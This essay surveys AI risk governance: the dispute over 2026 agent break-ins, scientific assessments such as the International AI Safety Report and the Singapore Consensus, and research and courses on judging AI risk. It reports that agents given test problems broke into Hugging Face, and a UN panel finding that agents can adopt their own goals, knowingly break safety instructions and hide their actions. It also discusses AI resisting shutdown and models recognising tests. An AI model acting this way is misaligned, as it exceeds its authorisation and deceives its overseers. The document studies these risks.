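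The October signatories accept much of LeCun's diagnosis. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* describes some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better isolation could have prevented, and therefore recommends air gapping. Unlike LeCun, the signatories don't think better engineering is enough. They want both stronger containment and more research on making models behave predictably.

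LeCun is probably right that competent isolation would have stopped the break-ins of 2026. He is less convincing when he says that the agents only did what people asked. OpenAI asked its agents to solve test problems, not to attack Hugging Face. A contractor who broke into a neighbour's house to finish a job would not be following instructions, even if someone had left the door unlocked. A better sandbox contains the problem of agents taking steps nobody asked for to complete a task, but does not remove it.

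His comparison with jets also supports the October signatories' case. Flying is safe partly because regulators certify aircraft, airlines have to report serious incidents, and investigators publish what went wrong. The signatories want something similar for AI containment. Someone who agrees with LeCun that the break-ins were ordinary engineering failures could support an incident registry without believing that AI might wipe out humanity.

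## Scientific assessments of AI risk

Yann LeCun and the signatories of the October letter disagreed about what the break-ins of 2026 showed. More signatures would not have settled the disagreement, but a scientific assessment might have helped. In an assessment, experts review the evidence on a question and report what it supports, how sure they are and where they disagree. They cannot forbid anything. Any influence they have comes from giving legislators, funders and companies a common account of the facts, which makes it harder for any of them to quote only the expert who suits them.

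Organisers of a scientific assessment fix its scope in advance and are supposed to choose authors for their expertise and for a balance of views, whereas petition organisers write a demand and look for people who agree with it. Outsiders review the assessment's drafts, and its authors grade their confidence in the findings. Someone who rejects a petition's demand learns little from its signatures, but may still learn something from an assessment.

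### How the climate panel reaches agreement

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The United Nations set it up in 1988, and it has produced six major reports. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how it works. Governments and organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau of experts selects the authors, balancing regions and disciplines. The authors form three working groups, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. They reach conclusions by discussion, not by voting. If they cannot agree, they report the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numbers ("likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%) and may set out rival interpretations.

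Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, explain that representatives of 195 governments approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the evidence. The process is laborious, but a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in later treaty talks.

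A full IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years. Critics also say the IPCC makes optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise, and focuses on expected outcomes because experts can agree on those more easily than on extreme ones. Focusing on expected outcomes would be a worse fault in an assessment of advanced AI, where much of the concern is about extreme outcomes. Bommasani acknowledges that AI experts disagree most about these extreme risks.

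### The proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, thinks AI policy has many sources of evidence and one good summary of that evidence, but no process for forming a consensus. A summary can show where experts already agree, but forming a consensus means bringing them together to argue until they agree on more. He wants NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, to run this process because more than 16,000 people attended it in 2024 and no AI conference has a better reputation. He considers the international AI summits too political to do it.

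He takes several lessons from the IPCC: include a wide range of scientists, record dissent, declare conflicts of interest, and inform policy without prescribing it. He then suggests three cheap pilots:

- a standing working group that would meet through the year and present its conclusions at NeurIPS
- a one-year track for papers that survey scientists' views or try to reconcile conflicting evidence
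- a debate in the main programme on a disputed question, with surveys of the community before and after the conference

His two sample topics are well chosen, because legislators need answers that only scientists can give. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them by methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on what that is. They also disagree about thresholds. President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but some researchers think computing power is a poor guide to risk.

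Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on policy, and that he has picked questions that depend more on expertise than ideology. He expects others to say that the field is too divided, since some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and others consider it a normal technology. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. For example, experts largely agree that they should judge an open model by how much risk it adds to what already exists, although they disagree about how much it adds.

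This answer works for tests and thresholds but less well for loss of control, because people who agree on a measurement can still disagree about whether its result justifies slowing down. NeurIPS also depends heavily on the AI industry for funding, and many of its attendees and some of its leaders work in the industry. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for peer review can manage this. But recusal would be harder here than in peer review, where a reviewer with a conflict can hand the paper to somebody else, because a large part of the conference would have a stake in which models a law covers.

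The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit founded in 2024 whose president is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is another possible host. It clearly works on policy, but Bommasani thinks it is too new to judge. At the end of its first conference, held in Paris in February 2025, it also issued a ten-point call to action that recommended binding safety standards and more public money for research. IASEAI could still run a sound assessment, but this advocacy would give opponents of regulation an easy excuse to ignore it.

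### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest equivalent for advanced AI to the IPCC's climate reports. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, in 2023, and the second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio chaired a writing team of more than 30 people, and over 100 experts contributed. Reviewers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The report covers misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and broader effects such as those on jobs, and it makes no policy recommendations.

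Britain said that IPCC practice had inspired the report's principles, but governments have far less power over this report than over the IPCC's. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the procedures for the first edition, gave Bengio the final say on the scope, the writers and the wording. Governments nominated a panel that commented on drafts, and members who still disagreed could have their views recorded in a footnote or appendix. Pouget and colleagues report that Ireland's representative objected to the "excessively negative" tone of the 2024 interim version. For the 2026 edition, the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content.

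Governments could not weaken the report's findings, but they don't have to stand by them. Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The 29 countries they list as having nominees on the panel include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 tries to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. On the central question of how fast AI will improve by 2030, its summary says progress could plausibly slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. That may be an honest account of the evidence, but probabilities would be more useful to a minister who has to choose a policy. The report does use new work by the OECD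 and the Forecasting Research Institute to make its scenarios more specific.

Another limit, noted by Pouget and colleagues, is that the interim version relied on published sources and had no way to include classified or proprietary data. This limit matters most for automated AI research inside companies.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 18 and 19 May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They came from universities, governments and competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July, is meant to contain only points of broad agreement. It started from the *International AI Safety Report*, the previous year's consensus and other lists of research priorities. A steering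 committee and all the participants received a draft, which was revised several times in response to written and in-person comments.

It divides research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and making society more resilient. The writers made resilience a separate area in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also sorted the priorities by policy problem:

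| Problem | Examples of research priorities |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Harder tests of models' hacking ability; faster ways to patch flaws |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Studies of how much a model helps an attacker; screening of DNA orders |
| Child safety and sexual images | Removing abuse material from training data; safeguards that survive changes to a model |
| Mental health | Preventing models from reinforcing harmful beliefs; gradual release, as in clinical trials |
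| AI agents in the economy | Confining agents so that mistakes stay contained; defences against hidden instructions |
| Open-weight models | Testing what happens if someone retrains a model to do harm; durable removal of dangerous knowledge |
| Loss of control and automated AI research | Tests that work even if a model recognises them; checks on AI systems that supervise other AI; measures of how much research is automated |

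It is impressive that Chinese and American companies helped draw up the same list. The writers attribute this to safety research often being a matter of mutual interest, much as Boeing and Airbus compete but share safety information. However, it was also fairly easy to agree, because nobody had to stop doing anything, and with seven problems and several priorities under each, most safety researchers could find their own work on the list. A funder with money for only two or three projects would still have to decide which mattered most.

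### Whether assessments are too slow

The One Hundred Year Study, the Stanford project that Horvitz traced back to the 2009 AAAI panel, reports every five years. A cycle of five years or more is much too slow for a field that changes within months. ChatGPT, for example, did not exist when the study's second report came out. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) covers the third report, which appeared on 10 November 2026.

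Even a yearly report can be too slow, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl acknowledged in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* in October 2025, when they published the first of their shorter "Key Updates". A second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts created in August 2025, also plans to publish briefs on fast-moving subjects between its annual reports, according to its *Preliminary Report*.

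The attack on Hugging Face was a good test of this arrangement. The *International AI Safety Report* had come out five months earlier and the UN panel's preliminary report ten days earlier, so neither could discuss it. The panel published a brief on the attack on 21 September, about ten weeks after it happened. That is very fast for an international scientific body, but by then OpenAI had paused some of its training, resumed it and begun releasing GPT-6 Astra.

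*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, helps clarify the dispute between LeCun and the October signatories. The panel wrote that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is close to LeCun's view. But it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as a sign of safety.

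Interim updates therefore answer much of the complaint about stale facts, but they leave less time for review. The UN panel released its brief as an "advance unedited version". Faster updates also don't make experts agree any sooner, so authors in a hurry may leave out what is contested. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreement. The panel notes in its preliminary report that "no member endorses every point" but, they argue, does not present the competing views. They want it to grade its confidence and publish each member's interests. The critics are at least partly friendly to the panel, since Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating it.

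The assessments are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee in Singapore, and Casper and Mindermann also worked on the report. Agreement among these documents therefore does not amount to separate confirmation. Bengio also signed the October letter on containment. He is entitled to do so, but it makes it easier for critics to dismiss his assessments as advocacy.

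### Whether anyone acts on them

The IPCC's reports informed the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, although global emissions have risen since 1988. AI assessments are much newer, and their influence is unclear. The number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, the year of the first *International AI Safety Report*, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. But new legal requirements and the deadline the companies had accepted in Seoul are more likely reasons for the increase.

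On the day of the UN panel's brief, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that they also called on governments to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The brief's publication can hardly have prompted a declaration made the same day, though the panel's earlier warnings may have contributed. President Trump, by contrast, rejected global control of AI at the same General Assembly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

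Casper and Mindermann hope that the Singapore priorities will inform research funding. The list was published in July 2026 and has had little time to influence funders, so its effect on grants is not yet known.

Companies may need stronger incentives more than better knowledge. Casper and Mindermann write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description, since confining agents was already on the Singapore list, to which an OpenAI employee had contributed. It would be unfair to expect one meeting to change a company's engineering in the eight weeks before the attack, but the need for a secure test environment was clear without a new assessment.

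An assessment could have more effect where a law already refers to expert opinion, as the AI Act does by requiring state-of-the-art testing. If scientists agreed on which tests were state of the art, regulators could hold developers to them without a new statute. The Singapore Consensus lists better tests among the things researchers still need to develop, so it does not establish which tests qualify.

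## Teaching AI researchers to judge risk

A scientific assessment can tell a researcher what experts agree on, but not whether the agent she is testing this week is safe to connect to the internet. She has to judge that for herself, often before anyone has published on the question. Doing this well takes several abilities:

- estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be
- knowing the main arguments about advanced AI, including their weak points
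- reading safety evidence critically, for example by asking whether a model that passed a test had recognised it as a test
- knowing when to raise an alarm, and with whom

A researcher can have some of these abilities without the others. She might know the arguments about loss of control but estimate probabilities badly, or estimate them well but keep quiet when her manager ignores a failed test. The list leaves out worry because people can worry too much or for bad reasons. But worry is much easier to measure than judgement, partly because nobody can score a student's forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 until the century is over. Several of the available studies measure worry instead.

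### How many experts know the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how well they knew some of the main ideas in AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 answered. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were safety researchers.

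One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. For example, an AI system whose only goal is to prove theorems can't prove any once it is switched off. If the hypothesis is right, a model might resist shutdown even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

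| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents to share certain sub-goals | 63% | 21% |
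| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

The gap in knowledge is real, but some of it is probably unfamiliarity with terms. In the same survey, 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data. Most of them must have applied it without knowing its name. Similarly, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. The safety researchers knew less than their colleagues about the harder machine learning concepts. Reading safety evidence critically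 requires knowledge of both safety and machine learning.

Respondents who knew the safety terms also tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less inclined to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with one answer accounting for about 5% of the variation in the other.

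Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. That may be true, but concern could also lead to familiarity, because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, which also funded the survey, and its applicants were presumably worried already. Experts interested in the topic may also have been more likely to answer the survey email.

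Even if learning the terms did make people worry, it would not make them better judges of risk. People who can define transubstantiation are more likely than average to be Catholic, but that doesn't show that learning the word converts people, let alone that the doctrine is true.

One part of the survey did test cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, got past this stage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

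### What an hour of persuasion can do

Newcomers change their views more easily. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of 89 audience members before and after the event.

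Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 participants who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

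The respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they answered the second survey right after hearing the speaker, who co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to report more concern. But the event probably changed some newcomers' minds, at least that evening.

It is unclear whether the discussion improved their judgement. The newcomers' confidence in their own estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. Kestin and Soares treat the fact that estimates and confidence tended to change together as further evidence that people had genuinely updated their beliefs, but people misled by a persuasive speaker would show the same pattern. Someone who hears an hour's discussion of a question that divides experts might reasonably become less sure of their answer.

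### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

People may need longer than an hour, and an opponent who argues back. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an exercise that gave participants both. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 and published the report in 2024.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. A teacher could copy most of the procedure:

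1. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.
2. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, then of the funder Open Philanthropy, and most of them questioned experts from organisations including DeepMind.
3. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views, then looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates.
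4. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of them into precise questions, and participants spent ten minutes forecasting each one.
5. Participants spent about an hour on each of the most promising cruxes and wrote down their reasons.
6. They gave their final estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. These numbers have to fit together. If *C* is the crux and *U* is the catastrophe, then

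P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* given *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* given not *C*).

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the overall risk at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The weighted average is 25%, so the estimates are consistent. It would be inconsistent to put the overall risk at 25% while believing that a crux has a 50% chance of happening and would bring the risk to 60%, because that possibility alone contributes 30 percentage points. A teacher can identify this kind of mistake without knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

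The most useful question for narrowing the disagreement was whether the evaluator METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical sceptic's estimate and a typical concerned participant's from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The eight weeks of discussion did little more to change participants' estimates. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, a development outside the project.

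The sceptics and the concerned group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They differed more over how quickly AI would go far beyond human abilities and how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

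Field's explanation of scepticism therefore doesn't fit these people well, since they had learned the arguments and still disagreed. The exercise also suggests that teachers should not judge a course by whether students end up agreeing. It is more reasonable to ask students to state an opposing case fairly and say what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, so the break-ins of 2026 might move them more than further essays would.

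The result may not generalise to most students, because the institute picked people who already disagreed strongly and had thought about the question before, whereas most students would start with weaker opinions. It does fit the result of an earlier and larger tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters did not materially change either side's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

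AI may not be unusual here either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars from various fields who had worked with their intellectual opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

People change their minds partly for social reasons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This fits Baum's view that shifting many researchers together often works better than persuading them one at a time. But when people update because their friends did, the whole group can end up wrong.

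Short-term forecasts offer a more independent check. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. A student who had made either forecast would have had evidence that they were underestimating the pace of AI progress.

### Teaching inside computing degrees

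Few computing students will spend 80 hours on such an exercise. Harvard's programme, described in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), instead puts short sessions on ethical reasoning into existing computer science courses. Northeastern University has done something similar since 2019 in computer science, data science and cybersecurity. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) explains that modules are appealing because they fit into an already packed curriculum without displacing another course. Students also meet ethical questions several times during their degree, which may reinforce what they learn.

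This format suits questions about a particular technique better than it suits loss of control, because students need to learn how developers train and test models before they can reason usefully about a model that hides its goals.

CS2023, the curriculum guidelines that ACM produced with two other professional societies, could reach many more students. The guidelines set out learning outcomes, such as being able to design a puzzle's "state space", the set of positions a program can search through. An outcome for judging risk could be equally concrete, such as being able to describe how a dangerous model might have passed a particular safety evaluation.

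Universities choose how far to follow such guidelines. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) counts 73 AI majors, 89 AI minors and 118 AI concentrations in American computer science departments, so AI is clearly becoming a subject of its own. But these counts don't measure how much the programmes teach about risk. An earlier attempt to compare AI courses with CS2023 is not much more useful for this, because it relied on word counts and on grouping courses with similar names.

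A general course on AI at the University of Texas at Austin spends one week on "AI Alignment and Existential Threats", with no assignment on the topic, according to *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025). *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) used a language model to score syllabuses on criteria such as inclusive teaching and critical engagement. These criteria are reasonable, but a course could get a perfect score without teaching students to interpret a safety test.

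### Courses and fellowships outside universities

People who want more can turn to organisations that specialise in AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which reports more than 10,000 alumni, runs free online courses on AI strategy, technical safety, governance and biosecurity. Each takes 25 to 40 hours, in one intensive week or part-time. A participant's outline of the 2025 technical course, *Technical AI Safety*, includes the limits of safety training, how models can deceive people, why current benchmarks are inadequate, and how to design tests that measure a model's worst behaviour. This material is fairly close to the third ability on the list, reading safety evidence critically.

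MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) works more like an apprenticeship. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, OpenAI or METR. They can watch an experienced researcher decide which results to distrust, which is hard to learn from a reading list, but they also pick up the mentor's blind spots. The programme reaches few people. It had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. Fellows in that cohort received a $15,000 stipend, housing and $12,000 for computing.

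### What the evaluations measure

A programme can please its students, teach them something, change their attitudes or change what they do later. Evidence that it did one of these things is poor evidence that it did the others.

| Outcome | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | More than 80% of students in every course in the *Embedded EthiCS* pilot found the sessions interesting. MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.2 out of 10. | People can enjoy a course without learning to judge risk. |
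| Knowledge and skill | Alumni graded research plans by the same cohort of MATS fellows. The median was 76 out of 100. | A final grade doesn't show how much anyone improved. |
| Attitude | Estimates of risk rose by an average of 6 percentage points at the Harvard event. Reading a short text had no significant effect in Field's survey. | A higher estimate may be a worse one. |
| Later conduct | MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. BlueDot Impact claims that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. | Many might have done so anyway. |

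In an experiment by McNamara and colleagues, giving students the ACM code to read did not detectably change what they said they would do, which is a reason to interpret the first row cautiously.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 programmes, including MATS and BlueDot Impact. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact did not define "impactful role" or explain how it had calculated its 25% figure.

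The missing comparison matters because these programmes attract people already heading into the field. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might otherwise have done, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% mentioned it with one. In another MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People this determined would often have entered the field eventually without the programme.

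MATS seems to help its participants. According to MATS, when alumni explained its effect on them in a 2025 survey, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections. But answering was voluntary, so these alumni may not be representative, and a stronger CV helps someone get a job without improving their judgement.

The audit proposes regression discontinuity as a cheap remedy. Programmes score their applicants and accept those above a cutoff. Applicants just below the cutoff are probably much like those just above it, so a later difference between the two groups is likely to come from the programme. Researchers could look up where both groups were working 18 months later without surveying anyone. Most cohorts are too small to give a clear answer, so several programmes would have to pool their records, with safeguards for applicants' data.

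In the discussion below the audit, a MATS representative replied that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety faster, and that admitting weaker fellows at random for an experiment would waste scarce time. He also argued that nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk, and that easily measured proxies might mislead. These are fair objections to a randomised trial, but they don't rule out following up applicants a programme has already rejected.

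Even a good study of careers would not answer the main question. In a MATS survey of its alumni, three reported working on AI capabilities, including two who worked on pre-training at Anthropic. Some safety researchers would say these two were adding to the danger, while others would say they were well placed to notice it. Their job titles don't resolve this disagreement, because a title doesn't show what someone does when a test goes wrong.

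Knowing when to raise an alarm is the hardest ability to test. A teacher could describe an AI agent that reached an outside server during an evaluation and a manager who called it a glitch, then ask students whom they would tell and what records they would keep. The exercise would be useful, if only because few people learn their company's reporting channels before they need them. But it wouldn't show whether students would raise an alarm at work, where doing so might put their careers at risk.

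### Whether safety courses teach one school's conclusions

Safety courses are open to the criticism that they recruit students to a cause. BlueDot Impact describes itself as building "the workforce that protects humanity", which assumes that humanity needs protecting. Many of these courses draw teachers and mentors from organisations founded on concern about advanced AI. Courses can also introduce bias through the terms they teach. Instrumental convergence, for example, is a contestable hypothesis about future systems, but students may learn it as a basic fact.

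One reply is that every subject has this problem. People who think infectious disease is unimportant rarely become epidemiologists, and nobody considers that a reason to stop teaching epidemiology. But epidemiologists can check their predictions against actual epidemics, which isn't possible with forecasts of human extinction. A stronger reply is that the sceptical forecasters learned the case for concern well enough to summarise it and still rejected most of it, so teaching people an argument evidently leaves them free to disagree. People who are concerned also disagree with each other, for instance over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, has made AI safer at all.

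The charge is more convincing when applied to how programmes measure success. Suppose a student takes a safety course, studies the evidence, decides that the risk is small and goes to work on crop yields. She would count as a failure in the placement figures whether or not she had judged well. A programme that wants to keep its funders happy therefore has a reason to prefer students who end up convinced of the risk.

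Teachers can reduce this bias by assigning work by the best opponents and grading students on how fairly they present it. The break-ins of 2026 would make a good case study. A class could read Yann LeCun's comments on them alongside the UN panel's brief. Students would have to identify which facts the two sides dispute, make a forecast they could check within a year, and review it at the end of that year.

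## AI education for schools, workplaces and governments

Most of the people whose decisions shape AI will never train a model. Voters choose between candidates who disagree about AI, legislators write laws on it, officials fund and buy it, and members of oversight bodies decide whether to believe a company's account of its own safety. Self-governance depends on these people too, because a published safety policy puts little pressure on a company if outsiders can't tell when the company has broken it. Non-specialists can learn to judge risky research, as the Cambridge review board did in 1976 after months of teaching, but few people get that much teaching about AI.

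AI literacy usually means general knowledge of what AI systems do, how to use them and where they fail. People can be good at using AI without knowing how it fails. For example, an office worker may get excellent summaries from a chatbot without realising that it can invent a source. Even a colleague who checks every source may not know how to assess Anthropic's warning that it could soon reach its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Most programmes teach people to use AI and spot its everyday failures, but not to assess claims about severe risk. Assessing such claims means asking who ran the tests, what they could have missed and whether independent experts agree.

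### The European Union's training duty

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The duty applied to a hospital using AI diagnostic software and to the company that made it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

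The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Organisations must still "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the law's preamble, a strict obligation did not suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller companies. The Commission and national governments must now help organisations comply, for instance by publishing practical examples. The new wording took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

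The duty now concerns an organisation's effort rather than the result, so an organisation could comply by running a course from which some staff learned very little. It still has to consider what its staff already know, how they will use the system and whom the system will affect. A hospital, for example, would struggle to justify training its radiologists with a generic video about chatbots. A think tank called interface interprets the new text as requiring organisations to have a reasoned basis for the measures they choose.

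The change may also matter less than it seems. According to interface, no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. If nobody could show that a course produced "sufficient" literacy, the stricter duty was already hard to apply.

Article 4 does little to help people weigh severe risks. It covers frontier developers, since they provide AI systems, but its focus is the systems that staff operate. A bank can comply by teaching its staff about credit-scoring software without mentioning biological weapons or loss of control. That is reasonable for a bank, but somebody else then has to teach the public about those dangers.

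### Nineteen competences for schools

On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a framework for teaching AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. Rowe (2026) reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. Schools are not required to follow the framework.

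The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) lists 19 competences, each with basic, intermediate and advanced levels. One is to evaluate whether to accept, revise or reject an AI system's output. At the basic level, pupils compare a chatbot's solution to a maths problem with their teacher's method. At the advanced level, they check rival AI-generated interpretations of a historical event against trusted sources and argue for one interpretation.

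The 19 competences divide roughly as follows, although some could fit in more than one row:

| Ability | Competences | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Using or building AI systems | 9 | Getting feedback from a chatbot; deciding which parts of a task to give to AI |
| Knowing how AI works, fails and affects people | 10 | Checking outputs; explaining bias; comparing energy use |
| Weighing claims about catastrophic misuse, loss of control or automated AI research | 0 | – |

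A broader definition of long-term risk would raise the last number to one, because the competence on energy use includes environmental damage. The German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), also lists 17 statements of background knowledge. None of them mentions catastrophic misuse or loss of control either, though one is that AI needs regulation and another is that some algorithms are difficult or impossible to explain.

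There are good reasons to leave human extinction out of lessons for seven-year-olds. But the advanced level is for teenagers who will soon vote, and a teacher could introduce the subject through the existing competences. One of these is to evaluate AI systems using test cases. A class that has done this could discuss how reliable a test is if the system recognises it and behaves differently.

Another part of the framework could make severe risks harder to understand. Advanced pupils learn to explain AI without attributing human traits to it, and the introduction describes AI systems as working without consciousness, understanding or intention. This is meant to correct a real mistake. In a US survey that the framework cites, 72% of teenagers had used AI "companions", and some had chosen to have a serious conversation with one instead of a person. But a pupil who has learned that AI has no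 intentions may dismiss the UN panel's warning about agents that adopt their own goals. That risk doesn't depend on AI being conscious, since even a chess program can play to win without wanting anything in the human sense.

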